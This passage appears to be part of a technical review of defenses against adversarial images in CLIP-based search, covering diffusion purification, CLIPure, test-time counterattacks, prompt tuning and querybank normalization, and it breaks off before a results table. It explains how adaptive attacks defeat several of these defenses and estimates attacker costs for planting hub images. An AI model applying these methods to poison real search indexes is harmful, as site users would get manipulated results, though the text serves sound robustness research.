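A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures by estimating the random noise added to its training photographs. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. DiffPure, the method introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022), starts from a noisy version of the attacked image instead. It has three steps.

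1. Add random noise to the attacked image x′, up to a chosen noise level t:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x' + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 for each pixel value. The number α_t falls from 1 toward 0 as t increases, so the image fades while the noise grows.

2. Remove the noise gradually. At each noise level, the network produces an estimate ε̂ of the noise, which implies an estimate of the clean image:

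$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat{\varepsilon}}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

The first estimates are blurry because the noise hides the details, so the process moves only a small way toward each one. It then adds a little fresh noise and repeats the calculation at the next lower noise level, continuing until the level reaches zero.

3. Pass the result to the classifier or, in a search system, to the CLIP image encoder.

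Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as noise increases. Their theorem doesn't establish how quickly this happens.

### How much of the attack survives the noise?

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) uses a common schedule of 1,000 noise steps, in which the variance of the added noise rises linearly from 0.0001 in the first step to 0.02 in the last. After 150 steps, the image and the perturbation are both scaled by √α_t = 0.89, and the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of √(1−α_t) = 0.46. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to the range from −1 to 1, so this standard deviation corresponds to about 59 of the 255 levels. A perturbation of 4 levels shrinks to 3.6, which is much smaller than the noise.

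That looks like more than enough noise to hide the attack, but the perturbation covers the whole image. Suppose someone knows a pattern that changes n pixel values by a levels each. They can add up those n values with signs that match the pattern. The pattern's contribution to the sum grows with n, while the noise grows only with √n. The ratio of pattern to noise is then

$$r = \frac{\sqrt{\alpha_t}\;a\,\sqrt{n}}{127.5\,\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}$$

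A pattern with a ratio far above 1 is still clearly present in the noisy image, and one near 1 is practically lost. The table gives the ratio for two attacks that change all 150,528 values of a CLIP image by the full radius, and for a distant tennis ball, 4 by 4 pixels, that differs from the grass by 40 levels in each color channel.

| Noise steps | Image strength left | Noise, in levels | Attack at 4/255 | Hub at 16/255 | Tennis ball |
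|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 97% | 31 | 48 | 191 | 8.5 |
| 150 | 89% | 59 | 23 | 94 | 4.2 |
| 400 | 44% | 114 | 6 | 24 | 1.1 |

At every noise level, the attack is a stronger signal than the ball. Reducing the ratio of the 4/255 attack to 1 would take about 700 steps, which would leave 8% of the image's strength. So the noise alone doesn't remove the attack. The network removes it in the second step because it has learned what photographs look like, and a perturbation computed for CLIP doesn't look like part of one. An attacker who knows about the purifier can search for a perturbation that the network treats as part of the photograph.

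### How much noise to add

With more noise, the network redraws more of the picture, which removes more of the attack but also more of the detail. In Nie and colleagues' classification tests on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell steadily as they added noise. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose until about step 75, then fell as the purifier removed the features that identified the object. Lee and Kim used a stronger attack and found the peak near step 200. Tuning the noise level against a weak attack may therefore set it too low. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) still describes finding the best number of steps as a challenge.

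Theory is little help in choosing the noise level. Nie and colleagues prove that the distance between the purified image and the clean original is at most the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the noise level. The perturbation term stays the same however much noise the purifier adds, so this limit is lowest with no purification at all. The limit covers only the possible damage, so the benefit of purification has to be measured by experiment.

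The noise level required for hubs is a serious problem. In the table, a hub at 16/255 has about the same ratio after 400 steps as an attack at 4/255 has after 150. This roughly agrees with an experiment in which Nie and colleagues purified portraits attacked at 16/255, adding noise for the equivalent of 400 to 500 steps. After purification, a classifier could still tell whether the person wore glasses in about 94% of clean portraits and 90% of attacked ones. But the diffusion model had been trained on portraits, which all have similar layouts, and the question had only two answers. In a photograph of a street or a kitchen, 400 steps would leave small objects like the tennis ball close to the noise level.

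The diffusion model fills in lost details with plausible ones. If the tennis ball comes back as a yellow flower, a classifier can still label the picture "golden retriever", but the picture no longer matches the caption "a dog chases a tennis ball". Color may also be a weak point. Nie and colleagues found that diffusion models are sensitive to color and that DiffPure can't defend against color-related corruptions.

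### What the first tests showed

On ImageNet classification, DiffPure with 150 noise steps gave a ResNet-50 a clean accuracy of 67.8% and a robust accuracy of 40.9% against perturbations of up to 4/255. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 reached 64.0% and 37.9%. The gap was larger for a small Vision Transformer, which reached 73.6% and 43.2% with DiffPure and 66.5% and 35.5% with adversarial training. Nie and colleagues attacked the purifier and classifier together with AutoAttack, averaging over 20 random draws per step.

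"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" also argues that purification copes better with attacks the defender didn't plan for. One CIFAR-10 test used an attack that slightly bends the image instead of changing each pixel value within a radius. Under this attack, a classifier trained against ordinary perturbations was 4.8% accurate, while DiffPure was 55.0% accurate. This would be an advantage over encoders like FARE, whose protection fades beyond the training radius.

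Other purifiers skip the full process of adding and removing noise. They use the diffusion model to judge how natural an image looks, and then adjust the image to improve the score. The score comes from the error in the network's noise estimate:

$$E(x)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\,\big\lVert \hat{\varepsilon}(x_t,t)-\varepsilon\big\rVert^2$$

A low error E means the image resembles the training photographs, so the purifier changes the pixels in the direction that lowers E. This is called likelihood maximization, because −E approximates the image's log-probability under the model.

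*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of purifier for CLIP, using the decoder of DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator. (The paper's own method cleans the embedding instead of the pixels.) The table gives the paper's figures for ImageNet classification, with attacks at 4/255.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no defense | 74.9 | 0.0 |
| DiffPure with DALL-E 2's decoder | 31.2 | 9.0 |
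| Likelihood maximization with DALL-E 2's decoder | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4 | 33.3 |
| Likelihood maximization with EDM | 69.7 | 18.7 |
| DiffPure, original version | 71.2 | 44.4 |

The figures in the last row match Nie and colleagues' results for a WideResNet-50, an ordinary ImageNet classifier rather than CLIP, with a diffusion model for ImageNet pictures. The table also includes a version of EDM, a more recent diffusion model, that used ImageNet's training set. The two purifiers that used no ImageNet training lost about 40 points or more of clean accuracy, and their robust accuracy was far below FARE's.

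Zhang, Bi and colleagues suspect that DALL-E 2's decoder generates worse images than EDM, so a better general-purpose model might do much better. Still, the results show that a site can't assume DiffPure's ImageNet scores carry over to CLIP. Even the 9% figure may be too high, because the attack used to measure it may have missed part of the gradient. Zhang, Bi and colleagues explain in an appendix that the attack on their own purifier had this problem, and the likelihood-based purifier runs a similar optimization loop.

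### Better gradients, lower accuracy

Attacking DiffPure requires a gradient through every denoising step. Storing all the intermediate results takes too much memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recomputes the intermediate images by solving a second equation backward from the purified image. Its memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. The gradient is exact in theory, but numerical errors in solving the equation can make it inaccurate.

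Lee and Kim tried a cruder approach, in which the attacker builds a shorter copy of the purifier, with perhaps five denoising steps instead of 100. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in a few large steps or many small ones, with slightly different results, so the copy's gradient approximates that of the full purifier. The attacker computes the exact gradient through all of the copy's steps, uses it to create a perturbation, and then runs the perturbed image through the full purifier.

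Lee and Kim compared the attacks on DiffPure on CIFAR-10 classification, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. PGD ran for 200 steps and averaged gradients over 20 random draws at each step.

| Attack on DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Backward-pass approximation, ignoring the purifier's gradient | 81.5 |
| PGD with the adjoint method | 74.4 |
| AutoAttack through a short copy | 63.6 |
| PGD through a short copy | 46.8 |

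The defense and the radius are the same in all four rows, so the 35-point difference comes entirely from the attacks. AutoAttack was weaker than plain PGD with enough random draws, which is another reason not to rely on it for randomized defenses. An adversarially trained classifier of the same design kept 66.0% under PGD, so the best attack moved DiffPure from several points ahead of adversarial training to 19 points behind.

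Part of DiffPure's apparent strength came from its random draws. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising process with a deterministic one, accuracy under their attack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. They attributed the drop to losing the protection of randomness. In Lee and Kim's tests with 100 noise steps, accuracy was 44.8% with random denoising and 37.2% with deterministic denoising, and with 200 steps the two were nearly equal. The two groups used different settings, but much of the original gap probably arose because Nie and colleagues' attack handled randomness badly.

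Keeping the details of the purifier secret helps little. Lee and Kim also attacked the random version using gradients from the deterministic one, and accuracy was 46.7%, only two points higher than when they used the random version's own gradients. Repeating the purification several times makes the exact gradient even harder to compute. But against a defense that purified each image five times, an attack that computed gradients through three rounds worked better than one that computed them through all five.

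On ImageNet, the re-evaluation lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy less. With a ResNet-50 at 4/255, it fell from 40.9% in the original test to 38.7%, a difference that sampling error alone could explain with 512 images. Lee and Kim ran only 20 PGD steps on ImageNet, a tenth of the number they used on CIFAR-10, because each step takes so much compute. The 38.7% is therefore an upper limit, and a longer attack might lower it considerably. If it held under a longer attack, DiffPure would be about as robust as an adversarially trained ResNet-50 (39.1%), with a clean accuracy of 71.5% instead of 63.9%.

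Attacks that don't use gradients are much less effective. Lee and Kim's own purifier, an improved version of DiffPure that cleans each image in eight rounds, kept 89.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the query-based Square Attack but 55.8% under PGD, which uses gradients. A site that builds its purifier from a public diffusion model may also face attackers who can compute gradients.

### Keeping the details keeps the attack

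One way to protect details is to keep the purified image close to the input. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced GDMP, which purifies the image several times and uses the original input to guide each denoising process. The guidance can measure closeness by squared pixel differences or by SSIM, which compares the structure of small regions in the two images.

Lee and Kim tested GDMP with and without guidance in CIFAR-10 classification at 8/255:

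| Guidance | Clean accuracy | Robust, backward-pass approximation | Robust, PGD through a short copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | 75.2 | 38.4 |
| Squared differences | 90.0 | 75.6 | 24.1 |
| SSIM | 93.8 | 74.0 | 6.9 |

Guidance raises clean accuracy by up to six points, but it also preserves the perturbation, because the input contains both the photograph and the attack and the guidance cannot separate them. The resulting loss of robustness is apparent only under the stronger attack. Developers of retrieval systems would be tempted to use this kind of guidance, since retrieval depends on details even more than classification does. If they tested it only with the backward-pass approximation, they would miss this loss.

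Averaging is a safer way to recover clean accuracy. With 200 noise steps, combining the predictions for 40 purified copies of an image raised clean accuracy by 8.2 points and left robust accuracy about the same. A search system could similarly average the embeddings of several purified copies. Details that the diffusion model adds would differ between copies and partly cancel out, while the main content would remain. This would multiply the computation by the number of copies.

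Nie and colleagues reported that putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier improved robustness, but under Lee and Kim's attack the combination was less robust than the classifier alone. One CIFAR-10 classifier had a robust accuracy of 69.0% alone, 58.2% behind a purifier with 100 noise steps and 53.0% with 200. A second fell from 55.3% alone to 51.5% with a purifier. Purification removes information that the classifier could have used, and the classifier already resists much of the perturbation. Purification might also make a robust encoder such as FARE less robust, so a site should test the combination before relying on it.

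### From class names to captions

Nie and colleagues, Lee and Kim, and Zhang, Bi and colleagues all measured accuracy on classification, not caption search, and Zhang and colleagues' hub experiments did not include a diffusion purifier. On clean ImageNet images, DiffPure lowered the WideResNet-50's accuracy by about five points, from 76.5% to 71.2%. The loss on clean COCO images could be much larger, because captions mention small objects and an ImageNet diffusion model was trained on a narrower range of scenes.

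To measure how much purification reduces retrieval accuracy on clean images, a researcher would purify the 5,000 COCO test images at several noise levels, encode them with CLIP and run the 25,000 captions as queries. Testing hubs would take more work, because the attacker has to optimize through the purifier and average over its random draws. The attacker could get the gradients from Lee and Kim's shorter copy of the purifier.

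Hubs made for CLIP alone would probably fail against DiffPure. The performance of hubs optimized through the purifier is harder to predict. The attacker has to get the purified image into a particular region of the embedding space, which is more demanding than causing a wrong label. But the perturbation limit of 16/255 is four times the radius used in the ImageNet tests, and an attacker may be able to draw faint shapes that the diffusion model preserves or sharpens.

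### The cost of cleaning a million images

Zhang, Bi and colleagues timed purifiers on CIFAR-10 images with a single RTX 4090, a powerful consumer graphics card. Multiplying their times by a million gives the time needed to purify a gallery of a million such images.

| Step | Seconds per image | One million images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP classification, no defense | 0.00036 | 6 minutes |
| Likelihood maximization with EDM | 0.25 | 2.9 days |
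| DiffPure | 2.22 | 26 days |

CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many, and if the time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, DiffPure needs about 109 seconds per image. A million images would then take one card about 3.4 years, or 100 cards about 13 days. This estimate is rough because larger images can make better use of the card's processors, but diffusion models for larger images also tend to be larger networks.

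A site only has to clean each gallery image once, and it can store the cleaned copies in case it changes its encoder later. A small archive could manage this, but a social network that receives a million images a day would need about 1,260 cards running constantly. Text queries take no longer than before, but the site has to clean each image query while the user waits. Nie and colleagues themselves call DiffPure unsuitable for real-time tasks.

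The more robust variants require more computation. For ImageNet, Lee and Kim's purifier runs eight rounds totaling 620 denoising steps and repeats the whole procedure ten times. That makes 6,200 passes through the network for each image, about 41 times as many as a 150-step DiffPure run.

Faster purifiers mostly use fewer denoising steps. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) calls the number of steps a critical bottleneck, since computation grows in proportion to it. *LightPure* (2024) aims for real-time purification on mobile phones. Using fewer steps may reduce robustness, however. Lee and Kim found that more denoising steps improved robust accuracy, especially with random denoising. If a purifier has very few steps, an attacker can also compute its exact gradient without running out of memory.

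The attacker also needs less computing time than the site, because one successful image is enough. A hub attack with 1,000 PGD steps and 20 random draws per step would run the purifier 20,000 times. This would take 25 days at 109 seconds per run, but only about 20 hours if the attacker used a copy of the purifier with five denoising steps instead of 150. Computing the gradients might double or triple that time. Getting past the defense would then take a few days on one graphics card, whereas running the defense took the site more than three years of computing time on the same kind of card.

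## Can the cleaning be done on the embedding or with the encoder alone?

A diffusion purifier processes every pixel of an image, usually many times, but a search system ranks images by an embedding of only a few hundred numbers. The system could therefore encode the image as it is and repair the embedding. It could also try to undo an attack without a diffusion model, by using CLIP's own gradients or changing the text prompt. These methods take far less computing time than DiffPure, but the best-known ones lost most or all of their robustness against attacks designed to account for the defense.

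### Moving an embedding toward likelier values

Zhang, Bi and colleagues propose CLIPure, which maximizes the likelihood of the embedding instead of the pixels. Its two versions estimate this likelihood differently.

CLIPure-Diff uses DALL-E 2's diffusion prior, a network that generates CLIP image embeddings from text embeddings. As with pixels, an embedding has a high likelihood if the network estimates the noise added to it with little error.

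CLIPure-Cos needs no extra network. It takes the similarity between the image embedding and a blank text template, "a photo of a.", as its estimate of likelihood. In practice the template is an average over 80 phrasings, all without a class name. If u is the image embedding and b the template embedding, both of length 1, each step is

$$u \leftarrow u + \eta\,\big(b-(u\cdot b)\,u\big)$$

and the purifier then scales u back to length 1. The expression in brackets is the gradient of the cosine similarity. It is always perpendicular to u, so each step rotates the embedding toward the template. Zhang, Bi and colleagues ran ten steps with η = 30.

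### One step in two dimensions

Let the template be b = (1, 0) and the image embedding u = (0.28, 0.96), which has a similarity of 0.28 to the template. The gradient is

$$(1,0)-0.28\times(0.28,\,0.96)=(0.922,\,-0.269)$$

Adding thirty times this to u gives (27.9, −7.1), which becomes (0.97, −0.25) when scaled to length 1. The similarity to the template has risen from 0.28 to 0.97, but the step was so large that the embedding moved past the template to the other side.

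The second step swings the embedding back. Its angle from the template is 74° at the start, −14° after one step and 68° after two. After ten steps it is 58°, not far from where it began. Zhang, Bi and colleagues describe this oscillation in an appendix and use it to explain why the method hardly affects clean accuracy.

The same calculation holds in any number of dimensions, because every step stays in the plane that contains u and b. Write the embedding as

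$$u=\cos\theta\; b+\sin\theta\; w$$

where w has length 1 and is perpendicular to the template. The purifier changes only the angle θ. But w is the part that separates this image from a generic picture, and an attack that turns a dog into a truck does most of its work there. If two texts are equally similar to the template, their order depends only on w, and ten steps leave it as it was. This is a deduction from the update rule, and it suggests that CLIPure-Cos can't reverse most attacks, even when the attacker has never heard of it.

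### The reported scores and the missing gradient

The published scores looked far better than that. Zhang, Bi and colleagues tested zero-shot classification with a ViT-L/14 encoder on ImageNet and 13 other datasets. They followed the procedure Schlarmann and colleagues used to test FARE and TeCoA, attacking the images with AutoAttack's two PGD variants. All accuracies are percentages.

| Defense | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 others, clean | 13 others, 2/255 | 13 others, 4/255 |
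|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CLIPure-Diff | 73.1 | 65.0 | 70.8 | 64.0 | 63.3 |
| CLIPure-Cos | 76.3 | 72.6 | 73.2 | 68.8 | 67.4 |

On the 13 datasets, the paper compares these scores with FARE trained at 4/255, which did better than TeCoA. It claims relative gains of 39.4% for Diff and 45.9% for Cos at 2/255, and 95.4% and 108% at 4/255. (The second figure seems to be a slip. FARE's own accuracy at 2/255 was 45.9%, and going from 45.9% to 68.8% is a gain of 49.9%.)

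CLIPure-Cos took 0.00041 seconds to classify an image, 14% longer than undefended CLIP, and CLIPure-Diff took 0.01 seconds. At these speeds, CLIPure-Cos would clean and encode a million small images in about 7 minutes and CLIPure-Diff in under 3 hours, compared with 26 days for DiffPure.

In the table, doubling the attacker's radius lowered the accuracy of CLIPure-Cos by only 1.4 points, and on Stanford Cars the accuracy of CLIPure-Diff rose slightly, from 65.9% to 66.3%. This is a sign of gradient masking, because a larger radius should help the attacker.

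The cause was one setting in PyTorch, the library used for the tests. CLIPure's steps already contain a gradient, so an attacker differentiating through them needs the gradient of a gradient. PyTorch computes this only when that setting is on. Otherwise it treats each correction as a fixed number that doesn't depend on the pixels, and PGD follows a useless gradient. The revised version of the paper states before its results that the attack was not genuinely adaptive.

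Zhang, Bi and colleagues now report two further tests, the gradient-free Square Attack and the backward-pass approximation. The table shows the results for classification at 8/255. All are for CIFAR-10 except the 0.1% figure, for which the revised paper doesn't specify a dataset.

| Attack | CLIPure-Diff | CLIPure-Cos |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluation: AutoAttack's PGD variants, incomplete gradient | 88.0 | 91.1 |
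| First evaluation: backward-pass approximation, 20 random draws | 94.6 | 93.5 |
| Correction: Square Attack | 74.6 | 3.3 |
| Correction: backward-pass approximation | 0.1 | not reported |

Over the 13 datasets, CLIPure-Cos averaged 3.56% under Square Attack and undefended CLIP averaged 3.61%, which is expected if the purifier leaves the ranking almost unchanged. CLIPure-Diff averaged 59.9%, probably in part because it adds fresh noise each time it processes an image, so a query-based attacker gets slightly different outputs for the same image. CLIPure-Diff offers little security in practice, because an attacker can download both the encoder and the diffusion prior.

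The appendix with these corrections still ends by calling CLIPure-Diff exceedingly robust, which the 0.1% figure contradicts. It also claims a lead of about 56 points over FARE and TeCoA under Square Attack, but its data don't support this. The appendix lists an average clean accuracy of 73.45% for both FARE and TeCoA, whereas the same paper's main comparison gives them 61.1% and 54.2%. The appendix's rows for the two models almost certainly come from ordinary CLIP encoders.

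### Counterattacks: pushing the image out of its place

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* defends the image with the attacker's own tool. Its method, test-time counterattack (TTC), runs PGD on the uploaded image x to move the encoder's output φ as far as possible from where it is:

$$\delta_{\text{TTC}}=\arg\max_{|\delta|\le 4/255}\;\lVert\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\rVert$$

No label is needed. If an attack has pushed the embedding of a dog photograph into the region for trucks, moving it out of that region may let the photograph match text about dogs again.

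A clean image would suffer from the same treatment, so TTC first tries to find out whether an attack has taken place. The test rests on a pattern that *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* calls false stability. After PGD has optimized an image, a little random noise moves its embedding less than it would move that of a clean image. TTC adds random noise n of up to 4/255 and measures the relative movement:

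$$\tau=\frac{\lVert\phi(x+n)-\phi(x)\rVert}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert}$$

If τ is 0.2 or more, the system treats the image as clean and classifies it with the noise still on it. If τ is smaller, the system takes two PGD steps, starting from the noise. The final correction is a weighted average of the noise and the results of the two steps, with weights of 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7%.

Raising the threshold made the defense more robust but lowered clean accuracy. On 16 classification datasets, under an attack at 1/255 by someone unaware of the defense, a threshold of 0.1 gave 61.5% clean and 18.1% robust accuracy. The chosen value of 0.2 gave 59.8% and 39.2%, and 0.4 gave 47.8% and 44.5%.

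The average of 59.8% is less than two points below undefended CLIP, but the loss varied widely between datasets. On CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT, clean accuracy with TTC was exactly the same as with random noise alone, so practically every clean image passed the test. On ImageNet, clean accuracy was 59.3% with noise alone and 49.4% with TTC, so many clean images must have failed the test and received a counterattack. With the five steps used against attacks at 4/255, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell to 34.0%, from 59.7% without a defense.

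TTC also works on top of a robust encoder. With a FARE encoder trained on TinyImageNet, it raised average robust accuracy at 1/255 from 20.0% to 33.9% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points. With TeCoA, robust accuracy rose by only 2.5 points. The counterattack depends on the encoder's sensitivity to small pixel changes, which adversarial fine-tuning reduces. For the same reason, TTC has to measure τ with the original encoder even when it defends a robust one.

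#### Variants, and attackers who know

Later methods vary the counterattack. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) explores more directions and reports 69.2% robust accuracy on STL-10 at 4/255, compared with 51.9% for TTC. On CIFAR-100 it scored 15.5% and TTC scored 9.5%. *FPT-Noise* fits the noise to each image and needs only two steps at either radius. It reports an average gain of 52.4 points over undefended CLIP at 1/255 and a loss of 1.1 points on clean images. The attacker in this test again doesn't know about the defense.

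*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* outlines an adaptive attack in which the attacker replaces the full counterattack with a single step, which has a usable gradient, and runs PGD on the result. The paper gives no scores for this attack.

*ATAC* (2025), which corrects an image with the help of altered copies, tests both TTC and its own method against two kinds of attack at 4/255. The first produces images that the correction can't fix. For TTC, these are images whose embeddings hardly move under the counterattack. The second is meant to keep the defense from starting, which for TTC means raising τ above the threshold while still causing a wrong label. Both defenses lost most of their robustness, but ATAC kept significantly more than TTC, and the attacks on it took much longer to compute. Keeping the defense from starting worked less well than defeating the correction, so the τ test wasn't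 the weakest part of TTC.

#### When the attack gives away the answer

Malik and colleagues found another reason why scores for defenses of this kind can be too high. Suppose CLIP mistakes a clean picture of a wolf for a husky. If a tester still attacks the picture using its true label, PGD pushes the embedding away from "wolf". A defense that reverses the push may carry the embedding past its starting point, so that CLIP now answers "wolf" and the defense gets credit for restoring a label that CLIP never gave the clean picture.

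Malik and colleagues call this label leakage. They find it especially severe in defenses that correct features, and say the reported results of two such defenses, AOM and Defend-CLIP, don't account for it. To prevent it, they propose attacking only the images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly and leaving the others unchanged. Label leakage may also explain why TTC, with a threshold of 0.4, scored higher on attacked tissue scans from the two-class PCAM dataset (57.4%) than undefended CLIP did on clean ones (52.0%).

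A retrieval test could have the same flaw if the attack pushes an image away from its own captions, because the direction of the push then depends on the correct captions. A test with hubs avoids this because the hub attack doesn't use the correct captions.

### Tuning the prompt for each image

Other defenses leave the image alone and adjust the text prompt, such as "a photo of a dog". *Test-time prompt tuning* replaces the fixed words around the class name with vectors. For each image, it makes many altered views, mostly crops, and adjusts the vectors until CLIP's prediction, averaged over the views, is confident. The usual measure of confidence is entropy, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability.

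Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, adapted this method to attacked images by dropping part of its objective. The entropy H of the average prediction p̄ over n views splits into two terms:

$$H(\bar p)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(p_i)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\Vert\,\bar p)$$

The first term measures the uncertainty in each view's prediction, and the second measures how much the predictions differ. Suppose one crop has escaped the attack and gets a 90% probability for "dog", while another still gets 90% for "truck". The average prediction is 50% for each, with an entropy of 0.69. Of that, 0.33 comes from uncertainty within the individual predictions and 0.37 from the difference between them. Minimizing the whole sum forces the two predictions to match, and both may end up as "truck". R-TPT minimizes only the first term, then combines the predictions, giving more weight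 to the more reliable views.

*Backdoor as Probe* (2026) compares R-TPT with other defenses under the same attack. On ImageNet classification, undefended CLIP had a clean accuracy of 68.1% and a robust accuracy of 0.6%. R-TPT had 71.2% and 60.0%, while TTC had 54.7% and 35.8%. TTC lowered clean accuracy by 13 points, but R-TPT raised it by 3, perhaps because averaging over views also helps with ordinary images.

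Several successors appeared in 2026. *SS-TPT* scores the quality of each view and uses the scores to tune the prompt and combine the predictions, so it can work with few views. *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* uses CLIP's attention to find parts of the image that the attack has left intact. It reports 45.7% accuracy on attacked images with a ViT-B/16 over eight fine-grained datasets and ImageNet, and a rise in clean accuracy from 61.4% to 63.0%. *TAME* keeps a bank of prompts and mixes them differently for each image. It claims a gain of at least 49.1% over the original CLIP under AutoAttack.

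These scores need the same caution as CLIPure's. Prompt tuning also runs an optimization inside the defense, and an attack that leaves out part of its gradient will make the defense look stronger than it is. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, warn that attacks that skip such inner loops may test an easier substitute for the real defense. Using AutoAttack doesn't solve this by itself, as the first evaluation of CLIPure showed.

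### Stored images and live queries

All of the scores above come from classification. What follows for retrieval is reasoning from how the methods work.

Prompt tuning is poorly suited to a search system because it produces a different text prompt for each image, which changes the text embeddings. In text-to-image search on COCO, each of the 5,000 gallery images would have its own prompt, so the system would have to encode every user's query 5,000 times. In image-to-text search, it would have to encode all 25,000 captions again for each query image. The averaging step could still be used. A site can encode several crops of an image, average their embeddings with more weight on the reliable ones, and store the result like any other embedding. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* tested a simple form of this with nine flipped and cropped views. Clean classification accuracy was 61.8%, slightly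 above undefended CLIP, but robust accuracy fell from 33.3% at 1/255 to 7.8% at 4/255, even though the attacker didn't know about the views.

CLIPure and TTC give each image a single embedding, which the site can compute once at upload. TTC with two steps needs about six passes through the encoder instead of one. That is little extra computation for a gallery and a tolerable delay for a user who searches with an image.

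If TTC wrongly treats a clean query image as attacked, one search goes badly and the user can try again. The same mistake on a gallery image leaves a damaged embedding in the index, where it affects every later search. The damage could be considerable, because TTC's objective is the same as that of an attack that pushes an image away from its original embedding. The site therefore runs a short attack at 4/255 on any photograph that fails the τ test. Classification often still works afterward, since the embedding only has to stay nearest to the right class name, but a caption search can fail after a much smaller shift. The results on ImageNet suggest that such false alarms would be common among ordinary photographs like those in COCO.

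CLIPure-Cos could also make captions harder to tell apart by favoring those closer to the blank template. In the two-dimensional example, ten steps raise the weight of a text's similarity to the template from 0.28 to 0.53 and lower the weight of everything else from 0.96 to 0.85. Class names in the same sentence pattern are probably about equally similar to the template, so their order hardly changes. Captions vary more. Suppose "a dog asleep in the snow" has a template similarity of 0.60 and a similarity of 0.22 to the image-specific part w, while "a picture of a dog" has 0.65 and 0.20. The detailed caption scores higher before purification (0.379 to 0.374), but the vague one scores higher afterward (0.516 to 0.506).

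Hubs expose a deeper problem with measuring likelihood by similarity to a generic text. In the hub experiments with ImageBind, a hub had a cosine similarity of about 0.86 to the mean caption embedding, compared with about 0.03 for a random image. Zhang, Bi and colleagues found the blank template at the center of the class texts. If the template is also near the center of the captions, CLIPure-Cos would rate a hub as far more natural than any real photograph.

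CLIPure-Diff has a better chance in principle, because its diffusion prior learned where image embeddings lie. A hub sits in the gap between images and captions, so the prior might assign it a low probability and move it back toward the image embeddings. That could stop hubs made for undefended CLIP. But an attacker who optimizes through the purifier would look for a position that stays close to the captions after the ten purification steps, and the classification results at 8/255 suggest that the purifier is unlikely to prevent this at 16/255.

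## Can perturbed gallery and query images be detected?

If a site can't reliably clean a perturbed image, it can try to detect the image and then reject it or rank it lower. It can check each image by itself for anomalies, such as an embedding that changes a lot when the picture is flipped. It can also look for gallery items that rank high for too many unrelated queries, regardless of what the items look like.

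An attacker can often remove the side effects of a perturbation, but can't stop a hub from ranking high for many queries without weakening the attack. Counting high rankings is therefore a good way to find hubs in a gallery, but it doesn't detect other attacks. A perturbed query image never appears in search results. A gallery image that an attacker has pushed away from its captions appears in too few, but so do many ordinary images, so a low count isn't enough to identify it. To detect these attacks, the site has to examine each image on its own.

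### Lowering the score of images that match everything

Researchers were correcting for natural hubs before anyone made hubs on purpose. Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (2021), in *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, use a bank of typical queries b_1 to b_N to measure how readily each gallery image matches queries in general. When a user enters a query q, the score of image x becomes

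$$\eta(x,q)=\frac{e^{\beta s(x,q)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\beta s(x,b_i)}}$$

An image that is similar to many bank queries has a large denominator, which lowers its score in every search. The constant β is an inverse temperature, and Bogolin and colleagues found that a value of 20 worked best.

They apply the formula only to some searches. The images that rank first for at least one bank query form the *activation set*. If the image with the highest raw similarity to the user's query is in that set, the system ranks the gallery by the normalized scores. Otherwise it keeps the raw ranking. This rule protects the site against a badly chosen bank. In a text-to-video search with a bank of film descriptions, normalizing every search lowered R@1 from 14.9% to 11.6%, while the selective rule left it at 14.9%.

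Suppose the bank has three queries, and a true match and a hub are both in the activation set. The true match has a similarity of 0.31 to the user's query and 0.31, 0.15 and 0.12 to the bank. The hub has 0.39 to the user's query and 0.42, 0.41 and 0.40 to the bank. The raw ranking puts the hub first. With β = 20, the scores are

$$\frac{e^{6.2}}{e^{6.2}+e^{3.0}+e^{2.4}}\approx 0.94 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{e^{7.8}}{e^{8.4}+e^{8.2}+e^{8.0}}\approx 0.22$$

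so the true match wins. Taking logarithms shows why. Ranking by η is the same as ranking by the raw similarity minus a fixed penalty for each image, which is the logarithm of the denominator divided by β. The penalty is 0.31 for the true match and 0.47 for the hub, and this difference outweighs the hub's lead of 0.08.

Unlike most of the other defenses, normalization improves search when there is no attack. Bogolin and colleagues found that it raised R@1 from 30.3% to 34.8% for text-to-image search on COCO with a CLIP ViT-B/32. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) reports a rise from 30.5% to 38.7% with the same method and to 40.8% with a newer one.

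### Hubs that survive normalization

Zhang and colleagues tested the method against their hubs, using ImageBind for text-to-image search on COCO. Without a hub in the gallery, normalization raised R@1 from 48.4% to 49.9%. The table gives the percentage of captions for which a hub ranked first or in the top ten. The attacker didn't take the defense into account.

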